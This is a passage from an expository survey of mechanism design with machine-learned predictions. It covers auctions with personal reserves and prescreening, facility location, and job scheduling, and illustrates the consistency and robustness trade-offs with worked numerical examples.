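All the simulations use two bidders. For each γ, Lobel and colleagues compare the best k-uncapped auction with the better of the two naive auctions, one of which ignores predictions while the other uses them as reserve prices.

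With a Beta(5,1) prior, which puts most values near the top of the range, the improvement is small. It is much larger with lognormal priors, where a few bidders have very high values. In the case with the heaviest tail, the better naive auction falls to about 0.82 of the optimal revenue at moderately high γ, while the best k-uncapped auction stays above roughly 0.98. The naive auctions either trust a prediction fully or ignore it, so with such a prior the seller risks losing a lot of revenue to a hallucinated high prediction or missing the large gain from a correct one.

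As with one buyer, measurement noise reduces what the auction earns, because slight overestimates lose sales. Without a buffer, the k-uncapped auction's worst result over all γ is 0.82 to 0.84 of the optimum for the Beta prior and 0.56 to 0.70 for the heaviest-tailed lognormal. Reducing the noise does not help. When Lobel and colleagues subtract a buffer wherever the one-buyer rule follows the prediction or the cap has been removed, the auction earns at least 0.90 of the optimum in every case they tried, and more than 0.977 in every lognormal case.

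The naive auction, also with a buffer, achieves 0.83 to 0.88 in the lognormal case at γ = 0.8. With the Beta prior, the two auctions are within one percentage point of each other, except at γ = 0.2 when the noise is large. This comparison somewhat favours the k-uncapped auction, because Lobel and colleagues tuned its buffer to each prior and noise level but took the naive auction's buffer from a formula.

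General theory does not guarantee results near 0.98. In *Separation between Second Price Auctions with Personalized Reserves and the Revenue Optimal Auction*, Ma and Sivan (2019) prove that when bidders share a prior whose virtual value may fall over some range, no choice of eager reserves can guarantee more than 0.778 of the optimal revenue across all such priors. They cite an earlier guarantee of 0.745. A posterior with a point mass has a virtual value that falls in this way, and two bidders' posteriors usually differ as well. The evidence for the k-uncapped auction is therefore limited to the priors used in the simulations.

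Sellers with records of past auctions might prefer to search for the best reserves directly. Paes Leme and colleagues show that this search is easy for lazy reserves but NP-hard for eager ones, so no known algorithm solves every eager case quickly. *LP-based Approximation for Personalized Reserve Prices* (Derakhshan, Golrezaei and Paes Leme, 2019) gives a method that guarantees about 68% of the best revenue that eager reserves could earn on the recorded bids. The k-uncapped rule avoids the search by computing each bidder's reserve from a formula, but it requires knowing the prior and γ.

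Eager reserves are also hard to test. A platform that tries them on half its bidders before applying them to everyone could easily conclude that good reserves lower revenue. With two uniform bidders, a reserve of 1/2 for both raises average revenue from 0.333 to 0.417, but a reserve for only one of them lowers it to 0.292. When the auction excludes that bidder for bidding below the reserve, the excluded bid no longer sets a price, so the other bidder gets the item for nothing. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that such partial tests never raise revenue when bidders share a prior with a rising virtual value, and simulations on bids from a large advertising exchange showed a similar drop.

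These results for personal reserves in the prediction model also assume that bidders' values are independent. Paes Leme and colleagues construct correlated bids for which one-buyer monopoly reserves earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the best reserves' revenue.

### Using predictions to choose who may bid

Some sellers invite only selected bidders, hoping that a small, strong field will compete harder. *The Role of Prescreening in Auctions with Predictions* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines whether machine-learned predictions make this worthwhile.

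In their model, m bidders draw values independently from the same prior. The seller announces a number n ≥ 2 of bidders to admit, then sees a prediction of each bidder's value and admits the n bidders with the highest predictions. Each prediction is either exact or hallucinated, as in the noise-free model above. (Their γ is the predictor's accuracy, so γ = 0.2 means a hallucination probability of 0.8.) The admitted bidders know who was admitted but never see the predictions.

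A bidder can learn about a rival's value from the fact that both were admitted. Suppose three bidders have independent values drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the predictor is perfect, and the seller admits the two bidders with the highest values. If the admitted values are v and w, the excluded bidder's value must lie below both, which has probability min(v, w). By Bayes' rule, an admitted bidder with value v gives each possible rival value w a weight proportional to min(v, w). A bidder with a value of 0.2 expects the rival's value to be about 0.55, while a bidder with a value of 0.9 expects about 0.66. The admitted bidders' values are therefore correlated, even though the original three were independent.

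Sun and colleagues show that the auction is equivalent to one without prescreening in which n bidders draw their values from such a correlated distribution. Most theory of correlated auctions assumes *affiliation*, a strong form of positive correlation in which a high value for one bidder always makes high values for the others relatively more likely. Values are affiliated when the predictor is perfect but generally not when it is imperfect, so Sun and colleagues had to derive the equilibria without that assumption.

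### Why an all-pay auction should admit only two

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins but everyone pays their own bid. Economists use this format to model contests, in which losers don't recover their effort. Sun and colleagues prove that with a perfect predictor, admitting exactly two bidders maximises revenue, provided an equilibrium exists in which all bidders use the same strategy and higher values lead to higher bids.

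With three uniform bidders and no prescreening, a bidder with a value of 0.5 wins when both rivals have lower values, which has probability 1/4. Under prescreening, the same bidder is admitted unless both rivals have higher values, so the probability of admission is 3/4. Once admitted, the bidder wins with probability 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3. Bidders bid more because they now have a better chance of winning. The equilibrium bid rises from 0.083 to 0.151 at a value of 0.5, and from 0.341 to 0.443 at a value of 0.8.

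However, the seller collects two bids instead of three, though the missing bid would have come from the bidder with the lowest value and would usually have been small. Revenue rises by about 24%, from 0.5 to 0.621. Sun and colleagues compare the same effects in their general proof: fewer people pay, each bids more, and those who remain have higher values on average. They show that the combined effect favours a smaller field at every point in the value distribution. In one of their numerical examples, with seven bidders whose values mostly lie near zero, admitting only two raises revenue by 31%.

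If the predictor is useless, admission is random and tells bidders nothing, so the seller should admit everyone. For predictors between useless and perfect, Sun and colleagues compute the best number of bidders to admit numerically and find that it never increases as accuracy rises. It often drops straight from everyone to two. Applying their formulas to three bidders with uniformly distributed values shows that admitting two is better than admitting all three only if γ is below about 0.28. At γ = 0.8, admitting two would cut revenue from 0.5 to 0.365.

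### First-price and second-price auctions should admit everyone

In a second-price auction, bidders bid their true values, so the seller receives the second-highest value among those admitted. Excluding bidders can lower this revenue but never raise it. Prescreening does no harm if the seller has a perfect predictor and so always admits the two bidders with the highest values, but a seller with an imperfect predictor may exclude one of them.

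In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid and losers pay nothing. Admission raises a bidder's chance of winning here too. This encourages higher bids because a small increase is more likely to overtake a rival, but it also discourages them because the bidder is more likely to have to pay the increase. With a perfect predictor, dividing by the probability of admission scales both effects equally, so they cancel. Each of the three uniform bidders would bid two-thirds of their value with or without prescreening. With an imperfect predictor, admitted bidders never bid more than they would in an open auction, and the strongest bidder may be excluded. Sun and colleagues conclude that admitting everyone is optimal at every γ, again assuming that a symmetric, increasing equilibrium exists.

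With everyone admitted and independent values, all three formats earn the same on average. Prescreening can raise revenue only in the all-pay auction, so the best all-pay revenue is at least as high as the best revenue from the other two, and strictly higher with a perfect predictor. Sun and colleagues prove that, with a perfect predictor and enough bidders, an all-pay auction that admits two earns more than the other formats do with one extra bidder. Three bidders with uniformly distributed values are enough, since the all-pay auction then earns 0.621, while a second-price auction with four bidders earns 0.6.

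These comparisons make prescreening look better than it is because they leave out other ways of using the same predictions. A seller with a perfect predictor could offer the item to the bidder with the highest predicted value, at a price equal to that value, and earn 0.75 on average from three uniform bidders. When the predictor is imperfect, prescreening should also be compared with an ordinary reserve price. A second-price auction with three bidders and a reserve of 1/2 earns 0.531 without predictions, and the two-bidder all-pay auction earns more only when γ is below about 0.2.

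The results for second-price auctions are compatible with those of Lobel and colleagues, who find predictions useful in that format, because the seller uses the predictions at different stages. A personal reserve excludes a bidder only after the bid has come in, and it also sets a minimum payment. Prescreening excludes people before the seller has learned anything from their bids, and it adds no minimum payment.

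### When the equilibrium or the secrecy fails

The condition that an increasing equilibrium exists is restrictive. For values with distribution function v^c and a perfect predictor, admitting two of m bidders satisfies it only if c is at most 1/(m − 2). Uniform values, where c = 1, satisfy it with three bidders but not with four. A low-value bidder who gets into a two-person auction from a large pool infers that the excluded bidders had even lower values, and so gains an unusually good chance of winning. This can make such a bidder want to bid more than someone with a somewhat higher value, in which case no increasing equilibrium exists and the theorem doesn't determine how many bidders to admit.

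Sun and colleagues also assume that the predictor is equally accurate for every bidder, arguing that a seller would normally apply one model to everyone. But one model may be much more accurate for a regular customer than for a newcomer. If accuracy differs across bidders, first-price and all-pay auctions generally have no symmetric increasing equilibrium, and economists can solve for asymmetric ones only in special cases. The second-price auction avoids this difficulty because truthful bidding remains an equilibrium. Lobel and colleagues avoid it too, since their auctions are truthful and can give each bidder a different γ.

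Keeping the predictions secret matters just as much. If the seller published perfect predictions, everyone would know everyone's value. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (2025) describes a related contest between groups in which all values are public. The two strongest group leaders randomise their bids and the other groups give up. For individual bidders with values v₁ > v₂, the stronger bids v₂/2 on average and the weaker bids v₂²/(2v₁), because the weaker one often bids nothing. With three uniform bidders, the seller would earn 0.4375 on average, less than the 0.5 available with no predictor.

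### Conflicting results on small fields

Two papers on contests reach opposite conclusions about admitting only a few contestants. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the organiser knows how the contestants' abilities rank, which is equivalent to perfect prescreening, and finds that every contestant tries hardest when the organiser admits everyone. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds that the highest effort is greatest when the organiser admits two contestants and gives the whole prize to the winner.

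The 2022 paper, which shares three authors with the 2025 prescreening paper, uses a different formula for what contestants infer from being admitted. For the three uniform bidders, this formula puts the chance that an admitted bidder with a value of 0.5 has the higher value at 1/5, whereas the direct count above gives 1/3. The 2022 formula makes admitted contestants too pessimistic and therefore understates their effort, which is a strong reason to prefer the 2025 result.

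The best shortlist size still depends on what the organiser wants. If the organiser can split the prize and wants to maximise total effort, Liu and colleagues find that the best contest gives equal prizes to everyone admitted except the person who comes last. The best shortlist then grows in proportion to the number of applicants, up to a limit of about 32% of them in large contests. A seller with one indivisible item cannot split the prize, so this reason for a larger shortlist does not apply to the auctions above.

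## The worst-case view: locating facilities and scheduling jobs with untrusted predictions

The seller in Lobel and colleagues' model knows the prior, the hallucination probability and the size of the measurement noise. A town council that buys a forecast from a software company may know none of these, since the model may be a black box and nobody may have measured how often or in what way it fails. Researchers who take the worst-case view treat such a prediction as advice of unknown quality and look for mechanisms whose guarantees need no assumption about how it goes wrong.

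### The case for worst-case guarantees

Agrawal and colleagues contrast their approach with Bayesian mechanism design on three points. The first is that good average performance comes with no worst-case guarantee. Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *To Trust or Not to Trust*. They note that the standard Bayesian analysis assumes perfect knowledge of the distribution. They accept this assumption as reasonable in some settings, but the mechanism guarantees nothing if it fails.

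Much Bayesian work requires only that honesty be best on average, given that everyone else is honest. If the prior is wrong, participants may also have reason to lie, and the designer then loses the truthful reports as well as the expected performance. This problem affects the all-pay auctions with prescreening, where the best bid depends on what bidders believe about one another, but not Lobel and colleagues' auctions, where truthful bidding is best whatever the others do.

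The third argument, from Agrawal and colleagues, is that learning a prior may require past buyers' values for the same item, whereas a machine-learning model can make a prediction from past values for similar items. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because a statistician can also pool data on similar items to estimate a distribution. Still, a worst-case designer doesn't need to learn how often predictions fail, as a Bayesian seller must. That is hard to learn for a shop that sees only whether each customer bought, not what the item was worth to them.

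How often a decision is repeated also matters. A shop that sells thousands of coats can let good and bad predictions average out, but a town that builds only one library has no later decisions to offset a bad prediction.

### Two papers from 2022

Two groups independently brought this approach to mechanism design in 2022. Agrawal and colleagues studied one problem, where to put a facility. Xu and Lu (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Predictions*, studied four: selling an item, buying a route through a network from the owners of its links, scheduling jobs, and placing two facilities on a line. Xu and Lu assume a prediction of every participant's private information, while Agrawal and colleagues assume only a prediction of the best location. The best location is easier to predict, because anyone who could predict every resident's preferred location could calculate it.

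Computer scientists had already used untrusted predictions in ordinary algorithms, where a common safeguard is to drop the prediction once it looks unreliable. Xu and Lu point out that this safeguard can destroy truthfulness. Suppose three residents live 0, 2 and 10 kilometres east of the town hall on a long straight road, and the council wants to place a library so as to minimise the longest distance any of them has to travel. The best spot is 5, halfway between the outermost residents, and this is also the predicted spot. The council builds at the predicted spot if it is within 1 kilometre of the midpoint of the outermost reports, and otherwise builds at the median report. If everyone is honest, the resident at 0 has to travel 5 kilometres. If this resident instead reports a location 4 kilometres west of the town hall, the midpoint moves to 3, which is more than 1 kilometre from the prediction,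 so the council builds at the median, 2, and the resident has to travel only 2 kilometres.

A designer therefore has to build the prediction into the rules from the start so that nobody can gain by making it look wrong.

In their annotated reading list, *Mechanism Design with Predictions*, Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Tan (2023) credit both 2022 papers with starting the field. By June 2023 the list also covered facilities that residents want far away, rules for sharing costs among self-interested users of a network, and a general method for using side information to raise both revenue and the participants' total benefit. One older entry is a 2017 paper in which Andres Muñoz Medina and Sergei Vassilvitskii set reserve prices in advertising auctions from predicted bids. They related revenue to the size of the prediction error but guaranteed no minimum revenue when predictions were bad.

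### A library on a straight road

Agrawal and colleagues' rule for the road, MinMaxP, places the facility at the predicted spot if that spot lies between the two outermost reports. Otherwise, it places the facility at whichever outermost report is nearer to the prediction.

The rule is truthful because no resident can bring the library closer by lying about where they live. Consider a resident who lives west of the predicted spot. If everyone else lives further west, the prediction lies east of all the reports, so the council builds at this resident's own location and the resident has nothing to gain. Otherwise the library is built somewhere to the resident's east. Reporting a location further west doesn't change where it is built, and reporting one further east can only move it further away, for example by extending the range of reports towards a distant prediction. The same argument applies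 in reverse to residents who live east of the predicted spot.

The consistency is 1 because the best location is the midpoint between the outermost residents, so a correct prediction always lies between them and the council builds there. The robustness is 2 because the library stands somewhere between the outermost residents whatever the prediction. Nobody therefore travels further than the distance between those two residents, and even the best location leaves someone travelling half that distance.

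The table applies the rule to the residents at 0, 2 and 10.

| Predicted spot | Library location | Longest distance | Multiple of the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Without a prediction, the council could truthfully implement the median rule, which builds at the median report. Here it would build at 2, making the longest distance 8, or 1.6 times the lowest possible, so the prediction of 40 leaves the town worse off than having no prediction. This is consistent with a robustness of 2, which limits only the worst ratio over all towns. The median rule's worst ratio is also 2, as when residents are at 0, 0 and 10. No deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a lower ratio without a prediction, so using the prediction does not weaken the worst-case guarantee.

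Chan, Lin and Wang (2025), in *Strategyproof Facility Location with Prediction*, prove that MinMaxP is the only deterministic truthful mechanism that treats all residents alike and has both a consistency below 2 and finite robustness. They also show that under MinMaxP, no group of residents can coordinate false reports so that some members gain and none lose.

### What protection costs in the plane

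In two dimensions, Agrawal and colleagues apply MinMaxP separately to the east–west and north–south coordinates. This amounts to drawing the smallest upright rectangle that contains every report and building the facility at the point in it nearest to the prediction.

The consistency is still 1, but the robustness worsens to 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The best location is the centre of the smallest circle around all the residents, where the farthest resident is one radius away. The rectangle fits inside the upright square drawn around that circle, and the corners of that square are √2 radii from the centre. The library is therefore at most √2 radii from the best location, and at most 1 + √2 radii from any resident.

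This can happen in a town with three residents. Suppose they live 1 kilometre north, 1 kilometre east and 1 kilometre south-west of a church, which is the best place to build. If the model predicts the spot 1 kilometre north and 1 kilometre east of the church, the council builds there because that spot is a corner of the rectangle. The resident in the south-west then travels 2.41 kilometres instead of 1.

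Taking the median of each coordinate, with no prediction, guarantees a ratio of 2. Agrawal and colleagues prove that any deterministic truthful mechanism that treats residents alike and has a consistency below 2 must have a robustness of at least 1 + √2. Using the prediction to improve consistency even slightly therefore weakens the worst-case guarantee as much as making consistency perfect.

Collusion is also harder to prevent in the plane than on the road. None of the mechanisms studied by Chan and colleagues for this setting prevents groups of residents from gaining by coordinating their reports. Chan and colleagues prove that any mechanism that does prevent this has an approximation ratio of at least 2, even with a correct prediction.

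### Minimising the total distance

The council might care about the total distance instead of the longest. On a road, building at the median report is truthful and minimizes the total, so a prediction adds nothing. In the plane, taking the median of each coordinate guarantees a total at most √2 (about 1.41) times the lowest possible. No deterministic truthful mechanism that treats residents alike has a better guarantee without a prediction.

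Agrawal and colleagues add the prediction to this mechanism as a block of extra votes. With n residents and a confidence setting c between 0 and 1, they add cn imaginary residents at the predicted spot and take the median of each coordinate over everyone, real and imaginary. The guarantees are

consistency = √(2c² + 2)/(1 + c)

robustness = √(2c² + 2)/(1 − c)

| Confidence c | Consistency | Robustness |
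|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 3.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.01 | 9.06 |

The first extra votes improve consistency the most and increase the worst-case ratio the least. Raising c from 0 to 0.2 removes half of the avoidable distance when the prediction is correct, and the worst-case ratio rises from 1.41 to 1.80. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 improves consistency by less than 0.05 and nearly triples the worst-case ratio. Agrawal and colleagues prove that no deterministic truthful mechanism that treats residents alike can achieve a better trade-off than the formulas describe.

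Agrawal and colleagues leave the choice of c to the designer, who should base it on how far they trust the prediction. That trust is hard to express without something like a probability. Suppose the council believes that the prediction is badly wrong with probability γ = 0.2 and otherwise correct, and weights the two guarantees by these probabilities. The best setting is then about c = 0.23. If γ is 0.5 or more, the council should set c to 0 and ignore the prediction. A council that does not name a probability still gets a valid guarantee from every value of c, but it has no principled way to choose among them.

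### Ordinary errors

Consistency describes performance when predictions are perfect, and robustness when they are badly wrong, but most real predictions fall somewhere in between. Zhao and colleagues warn that even the best possible pair of guarantees may not ensure good performance when the error is small but not zero. They cite examples of this brittleness from one-way trading, the problem of deciding when to exchange currency at fluctuating rates.

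The reply is to prove smoothness as well. Agrawal and colleagues define the error η as the distance between the predicted and the true best location, divided by the lowest possible cost. For the rectangle mechanism in the plane, they prove that the longest distance is at most

1 + η, and never more than 1 + √2,

times the lowest possible.

The proof uses the fact that if the prediction moves by some distance, the mechanism moves the library by at most that distance. A correct prediction would have put the library at the best location, so the library is no further from that location than the prediction is. Each resident's journey therefore grows by at most the prediction error, compared with the best location.

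The same reasoning applies to the total distance, where the guarantee is the consistency plus η, capped at the robustness. At c = 0.5, the guarantee is 1.05 when the prediction is correct and passes 1.41, the guarantee available without predictions, when η reaches 0.36. If the best location is 1 kilometre from residents on average, the prediction has to be within about 360 metres of it for the guarantee to be better than it would be without predictions.

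On the road, the guarantee is 1 + η, up to a limit of 2. In the table above, predictions of 6 and 9 have errors of 0.2 and 0.8, and the outcomes, 1.2 and 1.8, equal the guarantee. Chan and colleagues prove that no deterministic truthful mechanism can improve on this guarantee at any level of error.

This reply works for libraries because a library 100 metres from the ideal spot adds at most 100 metres to anyone's journey. A price one cent too high, however, can lose the whole sale, so a smooth guarantee for facility location does not imply one for revenue.

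Other allocation problems without money do allow smooth guarantees. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues study how to match people to resources, such as workers to shifts, when only the person knows which resources they could use. They measure the error as the share of the best possible total value that would be lost by using the predicted matching. With a confidence setting t of at least 1, their mechanism has a consistency of 1 + 1/t and a robustness of 1 + t, and its guarantee moves gradually from the first to the second as the error grows. No deterministic truthful mechanism has a better combination of the two. At t = 2 the guarantees are 1.5 and 3, compared with 2 for the best deterministic mechanism without a prediction.

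*Learning-Augmented Facility Location Mechanisms for Envy Ratio* (2025) studies mechanisms for keeping the best-off and worst-off residents as close to equal as possible. It shows how a deterministic mechanism's guarantee depends on the prediction error. A randomised mechanism has better consistency and robustness, but for technical reasons the paper gives no formula for its guarantee when predictions are neither perfect nor arbitrarily bad.

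### Random choices and more detailed predictions

A council can do better on the road without any prediction by choosing the location partly at random. It builds at the midpoint of the outermost reports with probability 1/2 and at each outermost report with probability 1/4. For the residents at 0, 2 and 10, the longest distance is then 7.5 on average, which is 1.5 times the lowest possible. The mechanism guarantees a ratio of at most 1.5 for every town.

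Randomness makes it safe to use the midpoint. If the resident at 10 reports 14, the midpoint moves 2 kilometres closer, which reduces the resident's average distance from the facility by 1 kilometre. But the eastern report is now 4 kilometres from the resident's true location, which increases the average distance by 1 kilometre, so the resident gains nothing from misreporting.

Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Shahkarami (2024), in *Randomized Strategic Facility Location with Predictions*, proved that a truthful mechanism with a consistency of 1 + δ, where δ is between 0 and 0.5, cannot have a robustness better than 2 − δ, even if it uses randomness. The council can achieve this bound for every δ in that range by choosing at random between MinMaxP and the randomised mechanism above. Choosing each with equal probability, for example, gives a consistency of 1.25 and a robustness of 1.75.

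The limit holds even if the model predicts every resident's location. This is surprising, because a more detailed prediction should make the designer's task easier. The consistency guarantee applies only when the prediction is correct, and a more detailed prediction is correct in fewer cases.

More detailed predictions do help in the plane. Balkanski and Shahkarami's mechanism uses a prediction of which residents would travel furthest to the best location. It selects at most three of them and randomly chooses the library's location based on their reports. Its consistency is 1.67 and its robustness is 2. No deterministic truthful mechanism can match this combination, however detailed its predictions.

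Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper adds the error to this picture. If the council uses the prediction-free randomised mechanism with probability q and MinMaxP otherwise, the guarantee on the road is

1 + q/2 + (1 − q) × min(1, η)

They also prove that if η can be as large as 1/2, no truthful mechanism, randomised or not, can guarantee a ratio below 1.5. The council can already guarantee 1.5 without a prediction, so a forecast that might be off by 2.5 kilometres cannot improve the worst-case guarantee for the residents at 0, 2 and 10. It could still improve the average result, which a Bayesian council would care about.

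### Scheduling jobs on other people's machines

When locating a facility on a road, predictions could help a great deal without reducing robustness. This is harder to achieve in scheduling. A planner has a set of jobs and n machines, each owned by a different firm. Only the owner knows how long each job would take on its machine. The planner pays the owners for their work and wants the last job to finish as early as possible.

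The simplest truthful mechanism gives each job to the machine whose owner reports the shortest time, and pays that owner according to the longest time they could have reported and still won. This is Vickrey's auction in reverse, run once per job. But one slightly faster machine may win every job. If ten jobs take 1 hour each on nine machines and 59 minutes each on the tenth, the tenth gets all ten jobs and needs almost 10 hours, whereas giving each machine one job would take 1 hour.

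Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen showed that this mechanism never takes more than n times the shortest possible time, and conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism could guarantee a smaller factor. George Christodoulou, Elias Koutsoupias and Annamária Kovács have since proved the conjecture, according to Chan, Lin and Wang (2026) in *Consistency–Robustness Tradeoffs for Strategyproof Scheduling with Predictions*. If the planner knew the true times, a fast algorithm could get within a factor of 2 of the shortest possible time.

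A planner with a predicted time for every job on every machine could impose a schedule computed from the predictions without asking the owners anything. Nobody could gain by lying, but one badly mispredicted job could run for any length of time. Xu and Lu's mechanism limited the ratio of the schedule's length to the optimal length, but for a constant consistency the limit grew with n³ for n machines, which is 1,000 for ten machines before any constant factor.

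Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Tan (2022), in *Strategyproof Scheduling with Predictions*, reduced the robustness to 2n with a consistency of 6. Their mechanism computes a planned schedule from the predictions, then multiplies each machine's reported time for a job by a weight and gives the job to the machine with the lowest result. The weights depend only on the predictions, so no owner can influence them and the mechanism stays truthful.

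Suppose machine A could do a job in 1 hour but is already busy, so the plan gives the job to machine B, which has a predicted time of 3 hours. Multiplying A's reported time by a handicap of 3 makes the two machines equal, and the tie goes to B. If B turns out to need 5 hours, A wins the job because its handicapped time is only 3 hours.

A predicted time of 100 hours on B and 1 hour on A would require a handicap of 100. If A really needs 1 hour and B needs 99, B still gets the job. Large handicaps are therefore dangerous when predictions are wrong, and the skill lies in using as few of them as possible. The mechanism goes through the jobs in order of predicted speed-up, starting with those that would gain most from leaving their planned machine. It reassigns each one to a faster machine and drops the handicap that was keeping it away. It stops adding jobs to a machine once their predicted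 length reaches b times the length of the whole planned schedule, where b is a number the planner chooses. (The paper calls this number γ.)

The consistency bound comes from adding up the work on one machine when the predictions are correct. The machine's planned jobs take at most one planned schedule length. The reassigned jobs take at most b lengths, plus at most one more because the last job may overshoot the limit. The total is at most 2 + b planned lengths. A fast algorithm can find a plan at most twice as long as the best one, so the consistency is 2(2 + b), which is 6 when b = 1.

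The robustness guarantee depends on how large the handicaps can be in total. If a machine still has a handicap of w on some job, it must have reached its limit, and every job reassigned to it had a predicted speed-up of at least w. Those jobs would have taken at least w × b planned lengths on their planned machines. All the jobs together take at most n planned lengths on their planned machines, so the sum of the largest handicap on each such machine is at most n/b. The factor without handicaps is n, and the handicaps add at most n/b to it, whatever the true times are. With b = 1, the total is at most 2n.

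The table gives the guarantees for ten machines, as multiples of the shortest possible time.

| Mechanism | Correct prediction | Any prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the prediction | 10 | 10 |
| Impose the planned schedule | 2 | no limit |
| Balkanski and colleagues, b = 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Cole, Gupta and Jangir | 4 | 25 |
| Chan and colleagues | 4 | 18 |

With six machines or fewer, the 2022 mechanism's guarantee is no better than that of a mechanism that ignores the prediction, even when the prediction is correct. Chan and colleagues' 2026 mechanism lowers that threshold to four machines. The only change is that it skips a reassigned job that would push a machine over its limit and tries the next job, so the limit is never exceeded.

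Chan and colleagues describe a mechanism by Cole, Gupta and Jangir that needs far less information. For ten machines and 100 jobs, it uses 111 predicted quantities instead of 1,000. A planner who doubts that any model could reliably estimate 1,000 quantities might accept this mechanism's weaker robustness.

Chan and colleagues also show that, with unlimited computing time, a handicap mechanism with consistency C has a robustness of at least (n − 1)C/(C − 1) or n, whichever is larger, and that their mechanism attains this bound. For ten machines, the bound is 18 at a consistency of 2 and 12 at a consistency of 4. For deterministic truthful mechanisms in general, they can rule out only a robustness below 10 in both cases, so a different design might do better.

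On the road, a mechanism could be perfectly consistent without weakening its worst-case guarantee, but for scheduling, Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Tan prove that any deterministic truthful mechanism with a consistency of 1 has unbounded robustness. Suppose machine A is predicted to need 100 hours for job 1 and 1 hour for job 2, while machine B is predicted to need 1,000 hours for job 1 and 100 for job 2. The best schedule gives job 1 to A and job 2 to B and takes 100 hours, against 101 if A does both. A perfectly consistent mechanism must choose this schedule if the predictions are correct. Now suppose that A really needs 0.1 hours for job 1 and 1.1 hours for job 2. A is then faster than predicted at the job it was assigned and slower at the other, so truthfulness forces the mechanism to keep the same assignment. Job 2 takes 100 hours on B, although A could have finished both jobs in 1.2.

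### How much error a schedule can tolerate

Xu and Lu introduced the term *error tolerance* for the largest prediction error at which a mechanism still performs well. They found that designers generally have to trade it off against both consistency and robustness.

In scheduling, the error η is the largest ratio between a predicted and an actual time, across all jobs and machines. An error of 1.2 means that no estimate is off by more than a factor of 1.2. Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Tan let the planner choose a tolerance in advance and strengthen the bias towards the planned assignment, so that errors within the tolerance do not change which machine gets which job. With b = 1, the guarantee is 6η² for errors up to the tolerance and 2n times the square of the tolerance for larger errors.

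For ten machines and a tolerance of 1.2, the guarantee worsens from 6 to 8.6 as the error approaches the tolerance, then jumps to 28.8 once the error exceeds it. In Chan and colleagues' version, it worsens from 4 to 5.8 and then jumps to 25.5. Both guarantees worsen gradually only within the tolerance, whereas the guarantee for libraries has no jump at any error.

Chan and colleagues tested both designs on standard benchmarks, creating predictions by adding artificial errors to the true processing times. Their basic mechanism beat the 2022 one in 17 of 21 settings, and their error-tolerant version beat its counterpart in 16. These results favor the new design, but because the errors were artificial, the tests don't measure how accurate a real predictor of processing times would be.

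The required accuracy is high because η depends on the worst estimate. With ten machines, the guarantee of 6η² is better than the guarantee of 10 without predictions only when η is below 1.29. For 100 jobs, all 1,000 estimates would have to be that accurate. Chan and colleagues' mechanism raises the limit to 1.58, but if a planner sets the tolerance that high, the guarantee weakens to 43.5 when even one estimate falls outside it.

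## The worst-case view in auctions: how much revenue a guarantee costs

Even a slight overestimate can lose a sale, so a seller who wants a guaranteed minimum must sometimes offer low prices and give up revenue from buyers who would have paid more. How much revenue the seller gives up depends on what the model predicts.

### Why a guarantee is expensive without a prior

Suppose a seller knows only that a buyer's value lies between 1 and 100. A price of 1 always sells but may collect only 1% of the value, and any higher price may collect nothing. The seller can do better by choosing the price at random. If the price is 1 with probability 0.178 and has density 0.178/p at each price p between 1 and 100, the buyer pays 17.8% of their value on average, whatever that value is.

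No truthful mechanism can guarantee a larger share. To see why, give every possible value z a weight of 1/z², and move the weight of all values above 100, which adds up to 1/100, onto 100 itself. The values that would accept a price of p then have a total weight of 1/p, so the price earns a weighted total of p × 1/p = 1. Every price from 1 to 100 earns this same total, and so does any random choice among them. The seller in effect has a budget of 1. Guaranteeing a share a of the value uses a/z of the budget at each value z below 100, and a at 100 itself. Over the whole range this comes to

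a(1 + ln 100)

which cannot exceed 1, so a is at most 0.178.

If values can reach 10,000, the best share falls to 0.098. With no upper limit, it falls to zero. Prasad and colleagues use the same budget argument to show that extra bidders don't help. Researchers therefore either assume a known upper limit or use the lower robustness benchmarks.

Deterministic auctions do much worse than randomized ones. *Randomized learning-augmented auctions with revenue guarantees* (Caragiannis and Kalantzis, 2024) explains why with an example in which two bidders both value an item at 1. To earn any revenue, a deterministic auction must sell the item to one of them for at most 1. If that bidder's value were 100 instead, the price would stay the same, because the winner's own bid doesn't affect the payment in a truthful auction. The seller would then collect at most 1% of the highest value.

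### Predicting every bidder's value

Xu and Lu keep the auction deterministic. They run an eager second-price auction with personal reserves, which they set using a prediction for every bidder. The seller picks a tolerance t of at least 1. The bidder with the highest prediction gets a reserve equal to that prediction divided by t. Other bidders whose predictions are within a factor of t² of the highest usually get a reserve of the highest prediction divided by t². Everyone else can win at the minimum price of 1.

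Suppose t = 2 and the predictions are 80, 30 and 5, so the reserves are 40, 20 and 1. If the predictions are correct, the first bidder wins and pays 40, half the highest value. If the first bidder's value is 45, the seller still collects 40. If it is 39, the auction excludes that bidder and sells to the second for 20. If the second bidder's value is also below the reserve, at 19, the third bidder gets the item for 1.

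If every prediction is within a factor of η of the true value, the auction collects at least 1/(tη) of the highest value as long as η is at most the chosen tolerance t. The guarantee collapses when η exceeds t. Xu and Lu prove that every deterministic truthful auction has a point at which its guarantee collapses. Suppose the predictions are 100 and 1, and the seller wants at least half the highest value when they are correct. The first bidder's price must then be at least 50. If the first bidder's value turns out to be 49 and the second's is 1, only the second bidder can buy, for at most 1. A higher tolerance preserves the guarantee under larger errors, but the seller then collects a smaller share of the highest value when the predictions are correct.

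Lu and colleagues study sellers with unlimited copies, such as downloads of a film. They obtain both full consistency and a fixed share of the robustness benchmark. If every prediction is correct, each bidder pays their full value. Bidders with values of 100, 10 and 8 would then pay 118 in total, whereas the best single price earns 100.

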